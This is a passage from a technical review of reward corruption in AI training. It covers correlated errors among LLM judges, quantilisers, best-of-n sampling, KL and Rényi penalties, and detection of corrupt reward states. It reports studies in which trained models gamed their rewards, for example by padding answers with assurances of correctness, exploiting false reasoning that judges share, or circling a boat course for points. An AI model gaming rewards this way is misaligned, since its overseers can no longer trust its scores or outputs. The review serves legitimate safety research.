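Models from different companies also share errors, although one might expect them to err more independently than the members of those ensembles, which had learned from the same preference data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third for random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different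 developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used four tests to measure how shared errors affect a panel of nine judges from seven developers. In three of the tests, the judges identified the relationship between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if judges with the same individual error rates had voted independently.

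| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 · 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same φ can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one test and worse on another.

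Some of these "errors" may be defensible, since people also disagree about many of the sentences. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, it was worth 2.0. The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify that judge without knowing the right answers.

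The effective number of votes is also only a summary of how judges' errors overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20 of 100 answers, and any two of them are both wrong about 10. All three may be wrong about the same 10, and then the majority is wrong 10 times. Or each pair may be wrong about a different 10, and then the majority is wrong 30 times, more often than any single judge, even though at least one judge is right about every answer.

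### Training a model against several judges

Shared errors do more damage in training than in evaluation, because training pushes the model toward answers that the judges overrate. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without showing it the right answers. The reward was the probability a judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and pad its solutions with assurances that the answer had to be correct.

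Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges from different model families, one of which was the model in training. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The model had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

Judges can also share a tendency to reject right answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The models did not learn to abstain when trained with lenient judges, so Yue and Vance also used strict ones that accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers.

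These strict judges often rejected correct capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve such answers in the training data. The trained models then refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former-state capitals they had known before training, although none of the test questions had appeared in training. Strictness explains part of this loss. Models trained with random rejections, which abstained about as often as models trained with a single strict judge, lost 19 and 50 per cent of these capitals. The rest of the loss arose because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer on this set of questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases.

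A panel can instead stay outside training and check the judge that supplies the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for models that answered medical and scientific questions. The training judge credited each criterion on a checklist, or rubric, that it considered satisfied. Three stronger judges from different developers then applied the same rubric. With a weak training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

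The panel therefore exposed many of the training judge's errors, but it could not expose errors in the rubric that all the judges used. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

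Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Leaving aside fixed differences between judges, let the score that judge j gives an answer be its true reward plus an error:

r̂ⱼ = ṙ + eⱼ.

Now add any amount h to the true reward of the answer and subtract h from every judge's error. The scores stay the same:

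(ṙ + h) + (eⱼ − h) = r̂ⱼ.

If every judge scores long answers 0.3 too high, for example, their scores match those that accurate judges would give if long answers were worth 0.3 more. More scores from these judges can't distinguish the two cases, as with the reversed twin in the No Free Lunch theorem. Disagreement between the judges reveals only the errors they don't share.

Averaging still helps with those errors. In an experiment with 32 candidate answers to each mathematics problem, choosing by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of problems, while a perfect judge could have found one for about 37 per cent. Using five judges was about 3 percentage points better than using one. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

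In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved a similar result for models trained against a fixed automatic grader. The record of training, with every answer and verdict, looks the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, so no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without reducing the number of correct ones. Auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are correct provides the missing information. Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training updates, and in their experiments, including one with a language model, wrong accepted answers became rarer and correct ones more common. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the grader's push towards errors.

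Even a few such checks can help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the right answer to 10 per cent of the training problems, the model's accuracy stayed stable in long training runs. With 1 per cent, it declined only slightly.

### One verified record

In these methods, the designers build the checks into training. An agent may instead receive a check among its observations and have to work out what the check implies. Nik Khah tested whether language models can do this in a game with two buttons. In each round, one button is worth a point and the other nothing, and a scorekeeper reports the result of the player's choice. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the payouts may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen.

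If the reports for each button flip after round 4, either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has started misreporting them, and the logs are identical in both cases. If the reports don't flip, either nothing has changed or both changes have happened and cancelled out.

A *verified record* gives the actual result of round 5 or 6 next to what the scorekeeper reported. The game's rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, so comparing the two results proves whether the scorekeeper is honest or lying. The record works like a report from a safe state. One record is enough because the rules allow only two corruption functions, one that leaves every result unchanged and one that reverses them all.

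Nik Khah asked three models whether the scorekeeper was honest, using 64 versions of the game in four wordings. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| What happened after round 4 | Qwen 32B correct | Qwen 72B correct | Llama 70B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Payouts swapped, scorekeeper honest | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Payouts unchanged, scorekeeper lying | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
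| Payouts swapped, scorekeeper lying | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models identified nearly all the lying scorekeepers but also labelled many honest ones as liars. The 72B model made this error in 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed and the record matched the report. It answered correctly every time the prompt stated what had happened, so misreading the question does not explain the errors.

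The detection rates mean little without the rate of false accusations, because a model that always answered "lying" would also catch every liar. If the payouts never swapped and one scorekeeper in ten lied, fewer than a quarter of the 72B model's accusations would be correct, given its error rates. An agent that reversed the accused scorekeepers' reports would usually be corrupting an honest reward channel.

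Irrelevant details strongly affected the verdicts on honest scorekeepers. The two Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record was about round 6 instead of round 5. Llama's accuracy fell by 21 to 32 points when the letter that stood for "honest" came later in the experiment's list of letters. Neither change moved the verdicts on liars by more than 4 points. Nik Khah offers no explanation for the difference.

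These are open models from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. They also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. A model that could compare the record with the report step by step might clear honest scorekeepers more often.

Nik Khah's own rules, fixed before the experiment, weaken some of the results further. They discount a score if the model was right less than 90 per cent of the time with the answer stated in the prompt, or if it did better with the record alone than with both the record and the stated answer. Applied to each situation separately, these rules exclude both of Llama's scores for honest scorekeepers and the 72B model's score when the payouts had swapped. The main claim therefore rests on the 72B model's 38 per cent rate of false accusations when nothing had changed (95 per cent interval roughly 29 to 48). The 32B model's lower rates of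 false accusation, 16 and 24 per cent, also satisfy the rules.

Nik Khah also tested whether the models would act on a correct verdict. Rounds 7 and 8 introduced two new buttons, and the models were asked which one was the winning button. If the scorekeeper is lying, the right choice is the button reported as losing. On logs where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, they still chose the button reported as winning at least 80 per cent of the time, and Llama did so more than half the time. However, this question came in a separate prompt that did not include the model's verdict.

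## Choosing at random among good options: the quantilising agent

Cross-checks need information from outside the agent's own reward signal, which designers don't always have. The other remedy that Everitt and colleagues studied keeps the ordinary signal and changes how the agent chooses. The agent picks at random from a long list of states with high observed reward, instead of going to the state with the highest, so it will usually avoid the corrupt ones.

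### Taylor's quantiliser

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilising as an alternative to maximising expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction f of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction. With f = 1 it imitates the person, and as f shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser.

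Discarding the lower actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by at most 1/f. Let c(a) be a harm, never negative, that action a causes and the utility function leaves out. Then

(average c under the quantiliser) ≤ (1/f) · (average c under the base distribution).

In MIRI's example, a program has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. If a human trader's plans have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1 per cent of those plans has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. A maximiser has no such limit, because the most profitable plan may be the one that crashes the market.

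Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden harm achieves more utility. Carey (2019) restates the reason for the limit in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If a strategy makes some action more than 1/f times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden harm may lie in that one action.

### Picking a state and staying there

The version for corrupt rewards uses a threshold δ between 0 and 1. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes to it and stays there. So the base distribution is uniform over states, and the cut-off is a reward level instead of a fraction of the distribution.

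The guarantee assumes limited corruption, meaning that at most q states are corrupt, and an easy environment, meaning that high true rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. For simplicity, we count every state as risky and write |S| for the number of states.

1. Because high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states have a true reward of δ or more. Let G be the number of these good states.
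2. The corrupt states do the most damage if all q of them are worthless and report high rewards. The list then has G good states and q bad ones, and the agent picks a good one with probability G/(G + q), which is at least 1 − q/G.
3. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).
4. To find the best threshold, write x for q/|S| and u for 1 − δ. The guaranteed reward becomes (1 − u)(1 − x/u) = 1 + x − (u + x/u).
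5. The sum u + x/u is smallest when u = √x, where it equals 2√x. The guaranteed reward is then 1 + x − 2√x = (1 − √x)².

No policy can get more than 1 per step, so with δ = 1 − √(q/|S|),

lim (t → ∞) of (1/t) · Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.968 and at least 32 states are good enough for the list. The agent loses up to 3 per cent by accepting any reward above the threshold, and has about a 3 per cent chance of picking the corrupt state. The total loss is at most about 0.06 per step.

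| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Largest possible loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With 100 risky states and two false readings, the RL and CR agents could lose 0.99 per step, while the quantilising agent loses at most 0.26. But because of the square root, the bound weakens quickly as corruption spreads, and it guarantees very little if a quarter of the states are corrupt.

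### Why the choice has to be random

Choosing at random helps when the false readings are in the states the agent seeks, as in the shower and the boat race. If the state where a predictable agent settles has a false reading, that agent gets the false reading every time, but an agent that picks at random from 32 states lands there only one time in 32. Random choice would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random, because a predictable agent would be just as likely to miss them.

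Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that takes about n log n steps on average for n items but about n² on some orderings. Programmers who can't rule out those orderings often shuffle the items first.

The guarantee holds on average over the agent's random choice. In the example with 1,000 states, an agent that happens to pick the corrupt state stays there for as long as it runs.

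Many other learning algorithms also include some randomness. An *epsilon-greedy* agent usually takes the action it values most and occasionally takes a random one. A *softmax* agent takes every action with some probability, but favours those it values more. Neither gives comparable protection, because they randomise over actions rather than states. In one environment, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Both agents value the 99 actions slightly more, so they choose the honest state at most 1 per cent of the time. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

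Picking at random among whole policies can fail in the same way. If there are many routes to a single corrupt state, all the policies with the highest observed reward may get it from that state. For environments where an agent can't earn much by standing still, Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent, which picks among policies that draw their reward from different states:

1. For every fixed policy, estimate how much each state contributes to its observed reward. This is the share of time the policy spends in the state multiplied by the reading there.
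2. Assign sets of states to some of the policies so that no two sets overlap. If a set has m states, each must contribute at least δ/m to its policy. Choose the sets that together cover the most states.
3. Pick one of the covered states at random.
4. Follow the policy whose set contains it.

For example, a policy that circles through four states with readings of 0, 1, 0 and 1 spends a quarter of its time in each. The two rewarding states contribute ¼ each, so they form a valid set for δ = ½. The agent is more likely to pick a policy with a large set. This helps because one false reading then spoils less of the policy's reward.

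The loss per step is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/N), where N is the number of states in all the sets together. For three separate loops of this kind, with one corrupt state among their six rewarding states, the bound is 0.58. The bound is often weak because agents spend much of their time travelling between rewarding states, which lowers δ. The procedure is also impractical, since even a 25-tile grid with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ fixed policies to evaluate. Everitt and colleagues intended the definition only for theory.

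They did speculate about two of their examples. The boat scored only about 20 per cent more by circling than by winning the race, so an agent willing to give up that much score could choose from many winning policies. Wireheading may require a long, deliberate sequence of actions, in which case few policies would achieve it. Both arguments depend on how many policies exploit the fault compared with how many do the task properly, and nobody has counted them.

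### Experiments on a grid and in games

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. They also tried two and four goal tiles, each again worth 0.9, and averaged the results over 100 runs as before. At all three thresholds, the agent's list should contain the goal tiles and the corrupt tile but none of the empty tiles, which are worth 0.1. An agent that picks evenly from that list would earn the averages in the last row.

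| Agent | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice from the list | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilising agent did far better than the others when there were two or four goals. Its results were close to the predicted averages, though they varied widely between runs because each run depended on a single pick.

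With one goal, the agent did worst at a threshold of 0.8, where half of the tiles it chose from had false rewards. This is the recommended threshold in theory for one corrupt state in 25, but the theory assumes that high rewards are common, which here means at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more. None of the grids has that many, so the theorem's guarantee of 0.64 per step does not apply.

However, the shortage of goals does not explain why the threshold mattered. All three thresholds should produce the same list of two tiles, with the agent settling on the goal in half of the runs and averaging about 0.45. Averages of 0.133 and 0.049 correspond to settling on the goal in only about 15 and 5 per cent of runs. The program apparently did not choose evenly between the two tiles, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain the difference.

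Carey tried Taylor's version on three harder tasks. Each had a misleading reward and a set of human demonstrations, which served as the base distribution:

- In Mountain Car, the reward was for being far to the right, but the real aim was to reach the finish line quickly.
- In Hopper, the reward was for leaning forward, but the real aim was to keep moving forward without falling.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, but the designers did not want the agent to raise it by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

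The quantilisers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the reward in all three tasks. A quantiliser that copied only the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in Hopper, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied.

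The guarantee requires a limit on how far the given reward can understate an action's true value. Carey proved that if there is no such limit but hidden losses are bounded, either imitation or plain optimisation has the better guarantee. If the error is unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Quantilising therefore suits rewards that are sometimes much too high but rarely much too low.

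### Objections

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find quantilisation appealing because it needs a class of actions to be safe, but not every action in it. They compare it to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But they raise several objections.

Lowering f seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly, and it raises the limit on hidden harm in proportion to 1/f. The 2017 theorem gives a setting, but designers need to know q to use it. A threshold of 0.968 suits one corrupt state in 1,000. If 32 in 1,000 were corrupt instead, they could make up half the list, although they would be only about 3 per cent of all states. Everitt and colleagues left open how an agent might adjust its threshold as it learns.

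Another objection is that the designers must first find a base distribution they can trust. A uniform choice over states depends on how they divide up the world. If they describe the shower as 50 states, one for each place to stand, a single faulty sensor produces 50 corrupt states. Human behaviour is a more natural base, and a language model trained to imitate human writing can approximate it. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) considers building a quantiliser from such a model, but concludes that it would gain little safety for a given level of power, because it is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. The quantiliser also requires a lot of computation, since finding an answer in the top millionth takes about a million samples.

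Demski and Garrabrant also argue that a quantiliser has no reason to remain one. When it improves itself or builds another agent, it may build a maximiser. MIRI replies that people seldom hand over their decisions to a maximiser. If the base distribution makes this action rare enough, the quantiliser will seldom take it, however useful it would be. This reply depends on the base distribution. Engineers often write optimising programs, so a quantiliser that imitates engineers may too.

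Taylor acknowledged that repeated decisions expose a further weakness. If an agent picks from the top tenth of actions ten times in a row, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, and the limit on hidden harm becomes meaningless. The 2017 agent avoids this by making one random choice and keeping to it. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on an online forum, reports that Vanessa Kosoy worked on quantilising in finite MDPs in 2018. It describes quantilisers as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

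### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models nevertheless use a similar method, *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can only be picked if it is among the n samples, so its probability of being picked is at most n times its probability under the original model. Best-of-100 sampling therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantiliser with f = 0.01.

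Increasing n raises the limit on hidden harm faster than it raises the possible benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. In that model, even a perfect judge's pick from n answers is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises this maximum from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, while the limit on hidden harm rises a hundredfold.

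A larger n can also make the chosen answers worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains this for questions with definite right answers. Let the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves, with means μ and standard deviations σ. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

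n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ).

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. A designer who misjudges the spread slightly can therefore choose an n that is hundreds of times too large. Picking at random from the highest-scoring answers would not solve this, because most answers at the very top are wrong. Random choice also fails to protect a quantilising agent when corrupt states outnumber good ones on its list.

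### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, such as the model before this training. The standard penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, where π and π₀ are an answer's probabilities under the new model and the reference policy. The KL penalty limits only this average, so a few answers can still become far more likely, whereas a quantiliser limits the largest value of π/π₀.

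Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors in the reward are *light-tailed*, meaning that large errors are extremely rare, relaxing the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true reward. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are less rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high observed reward while earning no more true reward than the reference policy.

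In one hypothetical case, faulty answers have a probability of 10⁻ᵏ and an observed reward of k³, but no true merit. Training raises the probability of one such answer to 1/k².

| Probability before | Observed reward | Probability after | KL divergence | Gain in average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.17 | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.022 | 100 |
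| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 billion | 1 in a million | 0.0023 | 1,000 |

The gain grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A quantiliser with f = 0.01 could raise the probability in the first row only to 10⁻⁸, for a gain of 0.00001. This failure can't occur in a CRMDP, where rewards stay between 0 and 1, but a learned reward model's scores may be unbounded. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, though they warned that future sources of reward might differ.

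Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied a family of limits that lies between KL and the quantiliser. It uses the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and penalises large values of π/π₀ more heavily as α rises. When α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and when α grows without limit it depends only on the largest ratio. The best policy under each kind of limit multiplies the reference probability of an answer by a different function of its observed reward r̂:

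| Limit | Factor applied to the reference probability |
|---|---|
| KL | Proportional to exp(r̂/λ), where a smaller λ means a looser limit |
| Rényi, order 2 | Proportional to r̂ − t above a threshold t, and zero below it |
| Rényi, order 11 | Proportional to (r̂ − t)^0.1 above the threshold, and zero below it |
| Largest ratio only | The same for every answer above the threshold, and zero below it |

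The last row is Taylor's quantiliser. Zhang and colleagues proved that under any Rényi limit with α above 1, heavy-tailed errors of a broad class can raise the average observed reward only by a finite amount. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, as its cap on the ratio suggests. These results limit how far the observed reward can rise, but they don't show that the true reward rises with it.

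They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a learned reward and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the training rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but exaggerates the extremes. With the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. The heavy tails were artificial, and the stronger reward model was also learned and had its own errors. Zhang and colleagues report a similar advantage in tests where training exploited real weaknesses of a reward model, which gave high scores to nonsensical text.

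The order-2 penalty is closely related to one based on the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in robotics research. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robots that search for actions with a high learned reward as they move. It derives a limit on how hard the robot should search and a condition under which it should not search at all. The planner can check the limit from its own calculations.

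Staying close to a reference policy may not always help. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on human preferences with three strengths of pull towards the reference policy, then trained each version further on a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose with the strength of the pull, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence, because they tested only three strengths and their proposed explanation fits poorly with their results. They suggest that a stronger pull makes the model's answers less varied, but the three versions began the second stage with almost identical entropy, a measure of that variety.

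Changing the reward instead of the penalty can also produce something close to a quantiliser. Participants in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, call training a quantiliser an open problem. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) offers a partial solution, which replaces each answer's score with its rank among the reference policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the KL penalty. With a penalty strength β of 0.01, training makes only about the top 5 per cent of answers more likely, and with 0.001 only about the top 1 per cent. Ranks have no heavy tails, and under the ideal trained policy no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before. The learned reward still determines the ranking, so if most of the top 1 per cent are wrong answers with inflated scores, training will make those more likely.

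## Corrupt states that stand out from their neighbours

A quantilising agent picks at random because it can't tell which of its high readings are false. To let an agent find the false readings from ordinary reward data, Jason Mancuso, Tomasz Kisielewski, David Lindner and Alok Singh make an assumption about rewards in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. They assume that similar states have similar true rewards, while a false reward is a spike that differs sharply from the rewards around it. If a robot's sensor reads 1 in one spot and close to 0 everywhere nearby, the sensor is probably wrong in that spot.

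### Smooth rewards and violations

The designers supply a distance d(s, s′) between every two states, measured in units of reward. The true reward is *smooth* if, for every pair of states,

|Ṙ(s) − Ṙ(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

Two states at a distance of 0.2, for example, can differ in true reward by at most 0.2. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity. A *violation* is a pair of states whose observed rewards differ by more than the distance allows:

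|R̂(s) − R̂(s′)| > d(s, s′).

If the reward readings of two states violate the smoothness condition, at least one of the states must be corrupt, because two correct readings would satisfy it. The violation doesn't show which one.

Smoothness also makes each reading informative about other states. If the reading at a non-corrupt state is 0.5, any state at a distance of 0.2 must have a true reward between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent therefore gets rough evidence about each state's reward from neighbouring states, without the extra feedback that cross-checking needs.

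Assuming that true rewards are smooth isn't enough to avoid the No Free Lunch theorem. Reversing every true reward leaves the differences between states the same size, so the reversed world is also smooth. If all the observed rewards are correct in the original world, nearly all of them are false in the reversed one, yet no pair violates the smoothness limit. The further assumption that false rewards differ sharply from those of neighbouring states therefore rules out the reversed world.

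### The detection algorithm

The algorithm works from the number of violations each state is involved in:

1. Count every state's violations and sort the states by this number.
2. Mark the state with the most violations as corrupt and set it aside.
3. Recount the violations among the remaining states.
4. Repeat until no violations remain.

The recount matters because a corrupt state creates violations for its honest neighbours, and these disappear when the algorithm sets it aside.

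Two honest states are never in violation with each other, so if there are k corrupt states, an honest state can have at most k violations. If each corrupt state is in violation with more than k honest ones, a corrupt state always tops the list of states ranked by violations until the algorithm has found them all. The agent doesn't need to know k in advance or have any safe states.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on two small grids. In one, a 5 by 5 grid called Corners, two corner cells each have an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6. Rewards here are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

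| Stage | Violations of each unmarked false corner | Violations of the start cell | Other honest cells with one violation | Other honest cells with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| After marking one corner | 8 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| After marking both corners | – | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The two false corners are not in violation with each other, since both read 11. Honest cells expose them.

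### Replacing the false rewards

The agent still needs some reward for the marked states. The algorithm gives each of them the lowest true reward that is consistent with its honest neighbours:

L(s) = max over honest s′ of [R̂(s′) − d(s, s′)].

For example, if a non-corrupt state has an observed reward of 7, a state at a distance of 1 from it must have a true reward of at least 6. The maximum of these lower bounds is the strongest. In Corners, the maximum is 6 for both false corners, which equals their true reward.

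If the algorithm has marked the right states, the corrected rewards are never higher than the true ones. Suppose also that some truly optimal policy never enters a marked state. Its corrected total equals its true total, and no other policy can have a higher corrected total, since that would require a higher true total. An agent that maximises the corrected reward will therefore find a truly optimal policy.

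If every optimal policy passes through marked states, the agent may lose some reward. Its regret is at most the amount by which the lower bounds understate the rewards an optimal policy would collect there. For example, if the best policy is to stay in a marked state with a true reward of 0.9 and a lower bound of 0.7, the agent loses at most 0.2 per step.

### Results on the grids

The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. In Corners, where an episode lasts eight moves, ordinary PPO reached an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48 out of a possible 64. Each step in a false corner inflates the reward by 5, so the difference of 25 corresponds to spending five of the eight moves there.

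With detection and corrected rewards, the agent reached the full 64, but it needed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many episodes as an agent that received the true reward directly. That slowdown is modest, but the grids were tiny and built to satisfy the assumption. The algorithm also compares every pair of states: 300 pairs on a 25-cell grid, and about 500 billion for a million states.

### Who supplies the distance

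The distance gives the agent most of the information it lacks. Suppose the six states of the example that defeated the CR agent lie in a row, with neighbouring states 1/6 apart. The readings rise by 1/6 from each state to the next, so there are no violations and the agent trusts them all. The swapped world, where state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 2/6, is no longer possible, because those rewards differ by 4/6 and the states are only 1/6 apart. But if the designers set the distance between every pair of states to 1, the smoothness condition excludes nothing and the agent does no better than before.

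Designers who set the distances too large will miss spikes, and those who set them too small will create violations between uncorrupted states. They can't find the right scale from the observed rewards without already knowing which rewards are correct.

Even a valid distance may produce too few violations to identify the corrupt state. In the robot's house, the true rewards differ by at most 0.8, so a distance of 0.8 between every two places is valid. The only violation is between the hall, with an observed reward of 0.1, and the shower, with an observed reward of 1, so the algorithm can't tell which is corrupt. If it marks the shower as corrupt, the kitchen's observed reward of 0.8 gives the shower a lower bound of 0, and the robot behaves correctly. If it marks the hall, the robot stands in the shower.

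### Goals, cliffs and smooth errors

In many tasks, the true reward also spikes. On Everitt and colleagues' 25-tile grid, the goal (0.9) rises above the empty tiles (0.1) almost as sharply as the corrupt tile does (observed reward 1). If the designers allow a change of 0.2 per move, the algorithm marks both the goal and the corrupt tile. It then gives the goal's reward a lower bound below the reward of an empty tile, so the agent has no reason to go to the goal.

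Allowing a change of up to 0.8 per move would accept the goal and still detect the corrupt tile in most positions, but only because the corrupt tile's reading is slightly higher than the goal's. If both read 0.9, no single limit for the whole grid could separate them. Designers could allow a steeper change around the goal, but they would need to know where it was.

Correcting rewards this way is more dangerous where the true reward falls sharply, as at a cliff. Suppose a path has a reward of 0.9, the drop beside it has a true reward of 0, and the designers allow the reward to change by at most 0.1 per move. The sensor correctly reads 0 at the drop, but the algorithm treats this as an error and replaces it with 0.8, so the agent receives a falsely high reward for going over the edge.

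The method can also fail when corruption covers a whole region. For example, ten states might lie in a row, 0.05 apart, all with a true reward of 0. Three sensors correctly read 0 and the other seven read 1. Each uncorrupted state is then in violation with seven corrupt ones, while each corrupt state is in violation with only three uncorrupted ones. The algorithm therefore marks the three uncorrupted states as corrupt and stops, leaving the seven corrupt states unmarked.

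A smaller region of false readings can also go undetected if the readings rise gradually from its edges, creating no violations. Errors in learned rewards may often be like this. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied overrated lists in general, so an inflated score for one list would not stand out among similar answers.

### Later work on irregular rewards

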